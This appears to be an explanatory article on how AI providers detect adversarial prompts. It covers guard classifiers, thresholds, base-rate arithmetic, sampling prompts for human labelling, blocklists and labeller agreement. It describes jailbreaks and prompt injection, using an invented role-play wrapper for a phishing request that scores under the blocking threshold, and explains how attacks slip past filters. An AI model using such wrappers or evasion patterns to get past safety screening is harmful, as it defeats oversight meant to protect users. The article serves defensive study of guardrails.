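# How Classifiers, Human Labelling and Blocklists Are Combined to Detect Adversarial Prompts to Language Models

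## What the system does and how its errors are counted

Companies that offer large language models to the public have policies on what the models may not help with, such as fraud or building a weapon. Training makes a model refuse most such requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round the training. Many providers therefore add a guardrail, a separate layer of screening that checks prompts before the model answers them and sometimes checks the answers too. Usually, classifiers score every prompt automatically, people read and label a small share of them, and blocklists store known attacks so that software can stop repeats.

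A *harmful prompt* is a request for something the provider's policy forbids. An *adversarial prompt* is worded to make a model or a filter break its rules, and it may or may not contain a harmful request. The most familiar kind is the *jailbreak*, which is meant to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to override the developer's or user's instructions.

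### One prompt from first score to later match

In an invented example, a user asks for a text message that poses as a bank and requests passwords, and he wraps the request in a long role-play about a character with no rules. Before the model answers, a *guard classifier* (a separate model that scores prompts, responses or both for harm) gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1. The greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 in the usage example on the page for Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a small classifier of this kind. The bank prompt scores 0.62, and the provider automatically blocks only prompts above a *threshold* of 0.9, so the prompt goes through. Whether any harm follows then depends on whether the model itself refuses.

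The bank prompt's middling score makes it worth having a person review. No provider can pay people to read every prompt, so software picks a small sample, partly using the classifier's own scores, which is called *active learning*. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the network company Cisco, where a borderline score moves a prompt up the review queue. A labeller reads the bank prompt beside the written policy and labels it harmful and a jailbreak. If a second labeller judges the same prompts, the provider can compute *kappa*, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance level.

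The provider then adds the verdict to the training data for the next version of the classifier, which should give similar prompts a higher score, though retraining takes a while. It also adds the prompt to the *blocklist*, a maintained list of words, patterns or example prompts. When an input matches an entry, the system blocks it or sends it for review. The entry might be the exact text, a pattern that matches the role-play whatever the bank is called, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A week later, someone else pastes in the same role-play with a different bank. The classifier, not yet retrained, gives it 0.62 again, but the prompt matches the pattern and never reaches the model. To save money, a provider can arrange its checks in a *cascade*, in which a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious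 cases to a more expensive one.

Swanda and colleagues explain why Cisco needs all of these parts. A classifier generalises, so it can flag an attack in words that nobody has listed. But it misjudges kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, and a new version can start blocking prompts the old one let through, so Cisco spreads the release of a new model over days or weeks. Cisco calls a list entry a signature and writes it in YARA, a pattern language that security firms use for malware. A signature hardly generalises, but it is fast, and it is predictable because engineers can test it on old prompts to see what it would block before they deploy it. People supply the ground truth, and their verdicts show when automatic labels have drifted and whether a false alarm comes from a weak model or a poorly defined rule.

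### Recall, precision and the base rate

Once the true labels are known, every prompt falls into one of four groups. A flagged prompt is a true positive (TP) if it is harmful and a false positive (FP) if it is harmless. An unflagged prompt is a false negative (FN) if it is harmful and a true negative (TN) if it is harmless. The important rates are ratios of these counts.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

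$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{base rate}=\frac{TP+FN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

*Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that a stage flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of harmful prompts among all prompts, before any screening. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, uses the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, which is one minus recall. It distinguishes this from the attack success rate, because an attack succeeds only if it passes the guardrail and the model then gives a harmful answer.

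Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate together. A common way to fix it is to score a set of harmless prompts and choose the value that only a small fraction of them exceed. In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, with a score $s(x)$ for each prompt $x$, a harmless calibration set $C$ and a permitted false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

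$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x): x\in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score below which a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the set lies. The detector flags $x$ when $s(x)>\tau_\alpha$. With 200 calibration prompts and $\alpha$ at 5%, about ten of them lie above the line.

The guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles $C$. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated prompts. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models supplied its signals. A false positive rate is therefore not very informative without a description of the traffic it was measured on.

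Now for the arithmetic that dominates the whole subject. Suppose a provider receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. (All of these figures are invented.) The classifier flags 950 of the harmful prompts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which makes 9,990. Precision is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%, so a reviewer working through the flags reads eleven or twelve prompts to find one that breaks the policy. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, the general formula is

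$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Lowering the false positive rate raises precision far more than improving recall does. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% instead would reduce the number of harmless prompts flagged to about 500 and raise precision to about 66%. When harmful prompts are rare, precision reaches 50% only when $f$ falls to roughly $r \times b$, here a little under 0.1%. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same problem in medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

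Raw accuracy, the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right, hides the problem. The hypothetical classifier with the 1% false positive rate is right on 99.0% of prompts, while a filter that flags nothing is right on 99.9%. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in their audits of OpenAI's labellers. Agreement between labeller and auditor could look excellent simply because nearly every prompt was harmless.

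Because harmful prompts are rare, labelling also has to be accurate. Swanda and colleagues argue that the error rate in labelling harmless prompts has to stay below the provider's target false positive rate. In the invented example of a million prompts, if labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they produce 9,990 bad labels, and nobody can find the classifier's 500 real mistakes among them.

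### Harmful intent and adversarial form

Error counts depend on which prompts the system is supposed to flag, and definitions differ. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, using the same no-rules role-play that carried the bank message. The request is harmless, but its wording is adversarial. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 screening systems, counts such a prompt as benign because it tests for harmful intent, not adversarial form. According to the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifiers instead mark a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is potentially harmful.

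There are arguments for and against blocking prompts by their form even when the request itself is harmless. A jailbreak wrapper is reusable, so someone who tests it on a harmless request can later use it for a harmful one. In prompt injection, the planted instruction may look innocent by itself (forward this file to that address), so the attempt to override the model's instructions may be the only thing to detect. But many people write role-play or are curious about jailbreaks, and blocking them withholds answers that would have hurt nobody. Blocking by form seems easier to defend for an agent that processes strangers' emails than for a general chatbot.

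The provider's choice changes every error rate. Suppose that 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts in the invented million come in a jailbreak wrapper, and that the classifier flagged 3,000 of these, out of the 9,990 harmless prompts it flagged in total. The classifier and its flags are the same under either choice, but the rule for what counts as a correct flag differs.

| | Flag harmful requests only | Flag harmful requests and jailbreak wrappers |
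|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ought to be flagged | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Precision | 9% | 36% |

The effect on real products can be much larger. Waibl and colleagues report that the commercial detector Lakera Guard had a 95.3% detection rate and an 81.9% false positive rate on jailbreak test sets. Those false positives are benign requests in jailbreak wrappers, which a provider would want flagged if it blocks every prompt that uses such a wrapper.

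A provider also has to decide whether it objects to what the user is attempting or to what appears on the screen. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco label the two separately, as intent and content, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may show none, yet the summary can repeat abuse aimed at a real person. Berlin and Swanda suggest that the provider of a consumer chatbot may want to act only on content, while a company's security team may want a record of intent.

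### How rare harmful prompts are in practice

Published base rates are scarce and hard to compare. Markov and colleagues reported in 2022 that 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI had sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported much higher rates among 10,166 prompts to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which they treated as a special kind of toxic prompt.

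Newer figures lie between those extremes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This measures distress rather than rule-breaking, but it shows how rare a serious category can be on a very large service. Berlin and Swanda report a harassment rate of 0.88% in Cisco's production traffic. None of these sources gives an overall rate of policy violations on a large commercial chatbot.

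The table shows the calculated precision of the hypothetical classifier, which has 95% recall, at each measured base rate.

| Measured category | Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate, Markov and colleagues | 0.017% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Self-harm, Markov and colleagues | 0.04% | 3.7% | 43% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts, OpenAI | 0.05% | 4.5% | 49% |
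| Harassment, Berlin and Swanda | 0.88% | 46% | 94% |
| Jailbreaks, Lin and colleagues | 1.75% | 63% | 97% |
| All toxic prompts, Lin and colleagues | 7.10% | 88% | 99% |

A classifier that looks excellent on the Vicuna demo's traffic would therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if a provider used it to find threatening hate in OpenAI's traffic.

The rates differ partly because the users differ. The Vicuna demo was free and anonymous, and Lin and colleagues concede that busier commercial services would better reflect ordinary users. They also kept only the opening prompt of each conversation and removed uninformative inputs, which changes the denominator. Rates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI's 0.05% of messages corresponds to 0.15% of weekly users, counting only users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rate for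 one category, such as self-harm, will always be lower than a rate for everything a policy forbids.

Definitions probably matter as much as any of this. Berlin and Swanda say that small differences in wording can change the share of flagged conversations by an order of magnitude. They had one language model label the same 392 test conversations under six definitions of each category. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on at most 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, a much vaguer category, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Cisco's full definition of non-violent crime includes film piracy, for example, and a provider that left piracy out would report a lower rate from the same traffic.

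Then there is the difficulty of measuring something rare with an imperfect instrument. The invented classifier flags 1.094% of the million prompts when only 0.1% are harmful, so anyone who took the flagged share for the base rate would overstate it elevenfold. A provider that knows its error rates can correct for them, since the flagged share $q$ equals $rb+f(1-b)$ and therefore

$$b=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

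However, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can make the correction very inaccurate. If the provider believes the rate is 1.05% when it is really 1.00%, the formula returns a base rate of 0.047%, less than half the true value. OpenAI similarly warns that its own figures may change materially as its measurement methods change.

For the same reason, a low flag rate is no evidence that few people are attempting harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The false positive rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.05%, but the flag rate doesn't show how many harmful prompts the traffic contained.

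## Choosing which prompts people label

Suppose a provider wants 100 examples of self-harm prompts to train a classifier, and self-harm makes up 0.04% of its traffic, the rate Markov and colleagues found at OpenAI. Labellers reading prompts drawn at random would have to read about 250,000 to find them. At half a minute each, this would take more than 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, and all but 100 of the labels would record no self-harm. For threatening hate, at 0.017% of traffic, they would have to read nearly 590,000 prompts. Providers therefore use the scores of an existing classifier to choose most of the prompts people label. As a result, people are less likely to see attacks that the classifier misses.

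### Sampling by score

The method that OpenAI published in 2022 had four steps.

1. Software draws a large random set of prompts from production traffic and masks any personal data in them.
2. The newest version of the classifier scores every prompt in the set for each category of harm.
3. Three samplers then work in parallel. One picks prompts at random, one picks at random among prompts that score above a threshold, and one picks the prompts whose scores are closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
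4. The software pools the picks and reweights them by their metadata, so that each group gets a weight proportional to the square root of its size.

The last step is meant to make the selected prompts more diverse. Markov and colleagues don't name the metadata, but suppose it is the customer account, and that one customer supplies 10,000 of the selected prompts and another supplies 100. After reweighting, labellers see ten times as many prompts from the large customer as from the small one, instead of a hundred times as many.

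Sampling prompts with high scores yields confirmed attacks, along with false alarms that can help train the next classifier. Sampling prompts with scores near 0.5 yields those whose labels should improve the classifier most, such as the bank role-play at 0.62. Only random sampling is likely to find an attack that the classifier scores near zero.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production prompts, picked about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the classifier. They then repeated the procedure, picking prompts purely at random. The table shows the share of picked prompts that belonged to each category, and how many prompts labellers would have to read at that rate to find 100 in the category.

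| Category | Random picks | Active learning | Prompts read per 100 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 2,900 falls to 250 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 18,000 falls to 1,600 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 111,000 falls to 5,400 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 333,000 falls to 15,000 |

The 22-fold gain for threatening hate is the largest but the least reliable. Each method picked about 6,000 prompts over the three rounds, so the 0.03% rate for random selection represents about two prompts, and one more would have cut the multiplier to about 13. The 12-fold gain for all undesired content is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of prompts. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

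It is less clear that the sampler for uncertain cases helps, since the published comparison combines all three samplers. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested active learning on German TikTok comments. They first had a language model discard comments not about immigration, which cut 277,902 comments to 25,974, roughly 22% of them hostile to immigrants. Within that richer pool, they compared four active learning strategies with random sampling, at up to 530 labels each. None reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to unfiltered pools. These results don't justify dismissing uncertainty sampling altogether, but most of the benefit probably comes from raising the share of rare positives.

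OpenAI's later *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, that pick out content about biology or self-harm for a slower reasoning model to review. This is automated review of live content, but it follows the same logic as sampling from high scores. Cisco's system moves borderline prompts up the review queue, which is evidence that uncertainty sampling is still in use too.

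OpenAI now masks personal data with a fine-tuned version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that covers eight kinds of data, including names, account numbers and passwords. On a standard test, the public version found 98% of the identifiers. It can miss unusual ones, and it can mask too much, which may remove details that a labeller needs. Consent narrows the pool of prompts further. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to test new models, it analysed only ChatGPT traffic from users who allow it to use their data for model improvement. A provider that applies the same rule to labelling may undercount attacks, because people who plan to misuse a service have a reason to opt out.

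### Skipping prompts that look harmless

A provider can also save labour by not having people read prompts that are almost certainly harmless. Lin and colleagues did this when they built their dataset of Vicuna prompts. Four researchers first labelled the same 720 prompts as a trial, and the team compared the labels with scores from two moderation tools, OpenAI's and Perspective. Neither tool had a threshold that cleanly separated toxic prompts from harmless ones, but prompts with very low scores were rarely toxic. The team accepted a 1% error rate in each band of scores. Under that rule, they could skip human review for about 60% of the prompts using Perspective and about 40% using OpenAI's tool, so they chose Perspective, with a cut-off of about 0.04. Of the 7,599 prompts in the first stage, 4,668 scored below the cut-off and skipped human review.

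In the trial, this cut-off missed one of the 48 toxic prompts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate reaches about 11%. The trial is even less informative about jailbreaks, since 720 prompts would contain only about 13 of them at the dataset's overall rate. Perspective caught only 1.2% of jailbreaks at its recommended threshold of 0.7. The cut-off for skipping review is far lower, so it must catch at least as many, but the trial's miss rate doesn't separate jailbreaks from other toxic prompts.

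The saving also matters less when harmful prompts are rare. In the Vicuna traffic, 7% of prompts were toxic, so after clearing 60% of the traffic, more than one in six of the remaining prompts is toxic. In the hypothetical set of a million prompts, only 1,000 are harmful. A filter of the same quality would leave 400,000 prompts, and labellers would have to read about 400 for each harmful one they found.

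A pre-filter's misses also tend to resemble one another. Suppose a new version of the bank role-play scores 0.02, so no person reads it. If the provider labels skipped prompts harmless, the next classifier trains on the wrong label and keeps giving that version a low score. The random sampler in OpenAI's method guards against this only if it draws from all traffic, including prompts the pre-filter would skip.

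A second pre-filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two classifiers over a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. A provider that relied on OpenAI's tool alone would have missed about 42% of the messages that at least one tool flagged.

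### Estimating how many attacks were missed

To find out what a filter misses, people have to read some of the prompts it did not flag. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments already labelled for toxicity. Its accuracy of nearly 95% was misleading, because it removed only a third of the 100,000 toxic comments. Checking only the removed comments would have measured the filter's precision, which was 58%, but not how many toxic comments it missed.

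The difficulty is the number of labels. To estimate a rate $p$ to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\frac{1-p}{p}\approx\frac{96\,(1-p)}{p}$$

Among the comments that the keyword filter let through, 4.1% were toxic, so about 2,250 labels would do. In the invented million, the classifier misses 50 harmful prompts among 989,060 unflagged ones, and the formula gives 1.9 million labels, more than there are prompts. (A correction for the limited pool brings this down to about 650,000, which is hardly more practical.)

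The remedy is to sample unevenly and then undo the unevenness with weights. If prompt $i$ had a known probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and the labeller finds it harmful, it counts as $1/\pi_i$ missed attacks. The estimated number of misses and the estimated recall are then

$$\hat{M}=\sum_{i\ \text{harmful}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\qquad \widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{TP}{TP+\hat{M}}$$

Suppose the provider splits its unflagged prompts into two bands by score and samples the upper band far more heavily.

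| Score | Unflagged prompts | Chance of selection | Labels | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 9,060 | 1 in 10 | 906 | 4 | 40 |
| Below 0.3 | 980,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 0 |

With 950 attacks caught and an estimated 40 missed, the recall estimate is 96%, close to the true 95%, and it takes fewer than 1,900 labels. But suppose ten of the 50 missed attacks are in the lower band. About one sample in a hundred will include one of those ten, which then counts as 1,000 missed attacks and lowers the recall estimate to 48%. Over many repetitions the estimated number of misses averages 50, so the method is unbiased, but any single result can be far off.

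Finding no harmful prompts in a sample of the lower band is also weak evidence that the band contains none. When a random sample of $n$ prompts contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. With 980 labels, the band could hold 3,000 harmful prompts, which would make recall only 24%. The same applies to the discarded TikTok comments. Hakimi and colleagues had a model recheck 500 of them, and it found none hostile. Even if all 500 verdicts were right, the discarded comments could have included about 1,500 hostile ones, compared with the 5,651 the same model found in the pool they kept.

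Labelling mistakes also distort the estimate, since one harmless prompt wrongly marked harmful in the lower band adds 1,000 attacks that never happened. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing company Pinterest handles this. When its daily estimate jumps, specialists check the positives that influenced it most before anyone accepts the change as real.

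Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of grouping items into bands. The chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as ordinary score weighting did, because a few items dominated the estimate.

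A poor classifier makes these estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as each prompt's chance of selection is recorded. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the risk score in their simulation, the interval became 63% wider but the estimate stayed centred on the true value. Wei and colleagues found that good score bands could save up to half the labels, and that bad ones waste labels without introducing bias. Labels from prompts chosen for their difficulty can train a classifier but can't be used to estimate its error rate on ordinary traffic, a warning OpenAI attaches to its own mental-health test sets.

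### Prompts from other sources

User reports are easy to collect, but they don't reliably show how common a harm is. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports, and Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for. The problem is probably worse for a chatbot, because the only person who sees a harmful request is usually the one who made it. Prompt injection is an exception, because the user is the victim and has a reason to report it.

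Users can also reveal problems without reporting them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Although the search was for misbehaviour by the model, it also found a user who wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Classifier scores give a much larger gain than this twofold one, but searching for worsening mood may find cases that the classifier scores as harmless.

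Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, supplies attacks before they appear in traffic. OpenAI's staff did this before each release of the 2022 classifier. Both problems they reported were false alarms. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, apparently because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high hate scores to text containing words that can refer to race, such as "black". Markov and colleagues concede that in-house red-teaming did not scale. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, brings in more people, but they tend to look for whatever the bounty rewards. Neither method shows how often an attack occurs in practice.

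Public collections are useful because attackers copy from one another. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in their collection were exact copies of texts circulating online, and one appeared 3,903 times from 211 users. A labeller needs to read such a prompt only once. But a collection's mix of harms may not suit a given provider. In this one, 88.5% of the toxic user messages were sexual, so it would offer little to a team looking for fraud.

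Classifiers trained only on public data also perform poorly on a provider's own traffic. Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's production traffic. For self-harm, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.063, where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and also adding 60,000 labelled production prompts raised it to 0.621.

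Synthetic prompts are most useful when a category has no examples at all. To start training its self-harm classifier, OpenAI had GPT-3 write texts from templates that varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI gave GPT-3 real examples, had it write more, and sent the results to labellers. This helped noticeably, as did template sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets. Adding these sentences trained the classifier not to treat naming a group as hateful in itself, and raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

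OpenAI then generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and assigned their labels automatically, counting a text as harmful if the instructions had asked for harmful text. The classifier performed worse with this data. Markov and colleagues suspect that noise in the data was the cause, and point out that most earlier studies where synthetic data helped had very few real labels.

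A newer option for a category without examples is a model that reads the written policy and applies it directly. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for developers who have too few samples to train a good classifier. But it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, so finding prompts for people to label remains worthwhile.

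## How people label prompts and how often they disagree

A labeller reviewing the bank role-play records whether the request is harmful, what category of harm it falls under and how severe it is, and separately records whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Labellers who have read the same policy often give different answers. If those answers determine what goes on a blocklist, they also determine which users it blocks.

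### The labelling task

A policy consists mostly of definitions. In *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), two Arabic-speaking safety experts judged prompts using hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes safety benchmarks. The category for non-violent crime covers responses that enable or encourage offences such as theft and fraud, so the bank message belongs there. Because the definition describes responses, a labeller who sees only a prompt has to imagine the requested response.

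Guidelines also have to specify how much a labeller may infer from a prompt. For the AIMS dataset in *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) told labellers to infer the user's goal from the text alone, without guessing at motives. Labellers had to describe the goal in one sentence, leaving out the attack technique. For the bank prompt, the goal is a text message that tricks people out of their passwords, whichever character writes it.

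The jailbreak question records the role-play itself. Keeping this label separate from the harm label lets the provider change its policy on wrappers later without paying for new labels. ToxicChat, the Vicuna dataset, labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, as Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues note in *CourtGuard* (2026).

OpenAI's 2022 policy defined severity levels within some categories. For violence, the highest level was extremely graphic content, the next was threats of violence or support for it, and the lowest was neutral description, which the policy allowed. The policy also allowed people to quote a hateful statement to comment on it. Markov and colleagues say that such levels can greatly reduce disagreement, because awkward cases have a defined level.

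Agreement is weaker when people rate severity on a numerical scale. On *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four raters' agreement had an alpha of 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for severity. Alpha is a measure similar to kappa. Each rater's median harmfulness score fell somewhere from 2 to 4, yet the raters ranked the categories in almost exactly the same order. They mostly agreed about which prompts were worse, but a provider that acts only above a fixed score would act on different prompts depending on who had rated them.

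The number of people who label each prompt varies with the budget and the purpose. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten labellers per item to check a small sample. Abdelnasser and colleagues had both experts label 500 prompts, found their agreement good enough, and then had one person label each of the other 10,254, which cut the work by 48%.

A provider that uses several labellers needs a rule for disagreements. For the *WILDGUARD* test set, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each item, allowed them to answer "unsure", and dropped items on which no two gave the same verdict. This makes sense for a test set, where doubtful labels would distort the scores, but on live traffic the same rule could discard many real attacks. On *DisaBench*, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. A fifth rater judged 57 of these (40%) harmful, while 17.5% of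 the other pairs were judged harmful.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Kappa corrects for chance with a short formula.

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which they agree. The chance level $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of harmful labels but assigned them to prompts at random.

Suppose Ana and Ben label 1,000 prompts from ordinary traffic. Each marks ten as harmful, but they have only two of these in common.

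| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 2 | 8 |
| Ana: harmless | 8 | 982 |

Ana and Ben agree on 984 prompts, or 98.4%. By chance, both would label 0.01 × 0.01 of the prompts "harmful" and 0.99 × 0.99 "harmless", which adds up to 98.02%. Kappa is therefore 0.0038 / 0.0198, or about 0.19. The low value is fair, since they agree on just two of the 18 prompts that either of them labelled harmful.

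The same thing happens in real data. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two people identify the variety of Arabic in 1,440 model responses. The two people agreed on 98.1% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.42 because nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic.

Kappa has its own drawback, because it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the labellers. If two people each label 90% of harmful prompts and 90% of harmless prompts correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of prompts whatever the mix, but their kappa varies widely with the share that are harmful.

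| Batch | Share harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| The invented classifier's flags | 8.7% | 82% | 0.36 |
| The whole invented million | 0.1% | 82% | 0.01 |

Some researchers therefore also report PABAK, a version of kappa that doesn't depend on the mix. For a yes-or-no label it is $2p_o-1$, which would be 0.64 in all three rows. But PABAK would also be 0.97 for Ana and Ben, which hides the problem that kappa revealed. For someone building a blocklist, the table of four counts is probably more useful than either measure.

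### Labels on borderline prompts

The AIMS dataset shows how well people label prompts that are hard for classifiers. Ferrao and colleagues started from WildGuardMix, a public dataset that Rao and colleagues built, in which machines had assigned most of the labels. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its English training prompts, used them to score the rest, and kept prompts whose average score was between 0.35 and 0.65. An appendix describes these prompts as a guard model's errors, but they were selected for uncertain scores, so they could include prompts that the classifiers got right.

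Six university students first labelled the same 30 prompts as a trial. Each then labelled about 320 without seeing the original labels, choosing from "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". The median time per prompt was 57 seconds, including the sentence on the user's goal. The researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because a student had marked the prompt as nonsensical, repeated, too ambiguous or one they didn't wish to label. That left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

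After merging the four answers into two, Ferrao and colleagues measured agreement on the 225 prompts that more than one student had labelled, and found a kappa of 0.55. The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of all prompts: 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Selecting uncertain prompts has two opposing effects on kappa. These prompts are harder, so people agree on fewer of them, which lowers kappa. But prompts from the middle of the score range are also likely to be a fairly even mix of harmful and harmless, which lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. If the mix was about even, a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%, and the same raw agreement on ordinary traffic would give a kappa near zero. A provider could therefore get a kappa below 0.55 on its own traffic, even though those prompts are easier on average.

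Other studies of labels on prompts used different mixes.

| Study | Prompts | Labellers | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 500 drawn at random from a mostly harmful collection | Two experts | 0.82 |
| *DisaBench* | Prompts about disability | Four raters | 0.63 |
| Rao and colleagues | 1,725 synthetic prompts, both direct and adversarial | Three per prompt | 0.55 |
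| Ferrao and colleagues | 225 borderline prompts | Two or more students per prompt | 0.55 |

Rao and colleagues got the same value as the AIMS study without selecting prompts for uncertainty, so the difficulty people have labelling adversarial prompts may be enough to explain it.

The 27.5% is even less representative. A classifier trained on a dataset's labels tends to be unsure where those labels are inconsistent, so selecting the items it is unsure about also selects for bad labels. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled, its label for the prompt differed from the human majority's on only 8%.

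A student's disagreement with an original label doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong. If two students disagree on about 22% of such prompts, much of the 27.5% could be ordinary human inconsistency. Ferrao and colleagues tested which labels were better by training the same classifier on each set. The students' labels raised its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811. This is weak evidence that the students' labels were better, because the confidence intervals for other classifiers in the same paper extend about 0.012 on either side.

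### What a label on the prompt leaves out

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, set out to find how often harmful requests get harmful answers. They gave seven open models 6,000 prompts from four public collections, which had already labelled each prompt as malicious or benign. A language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, which gave 41,944 prompt-response pairs with both labels. The two labels matched on only 50.46% of pairs, and kappa was 0.06.

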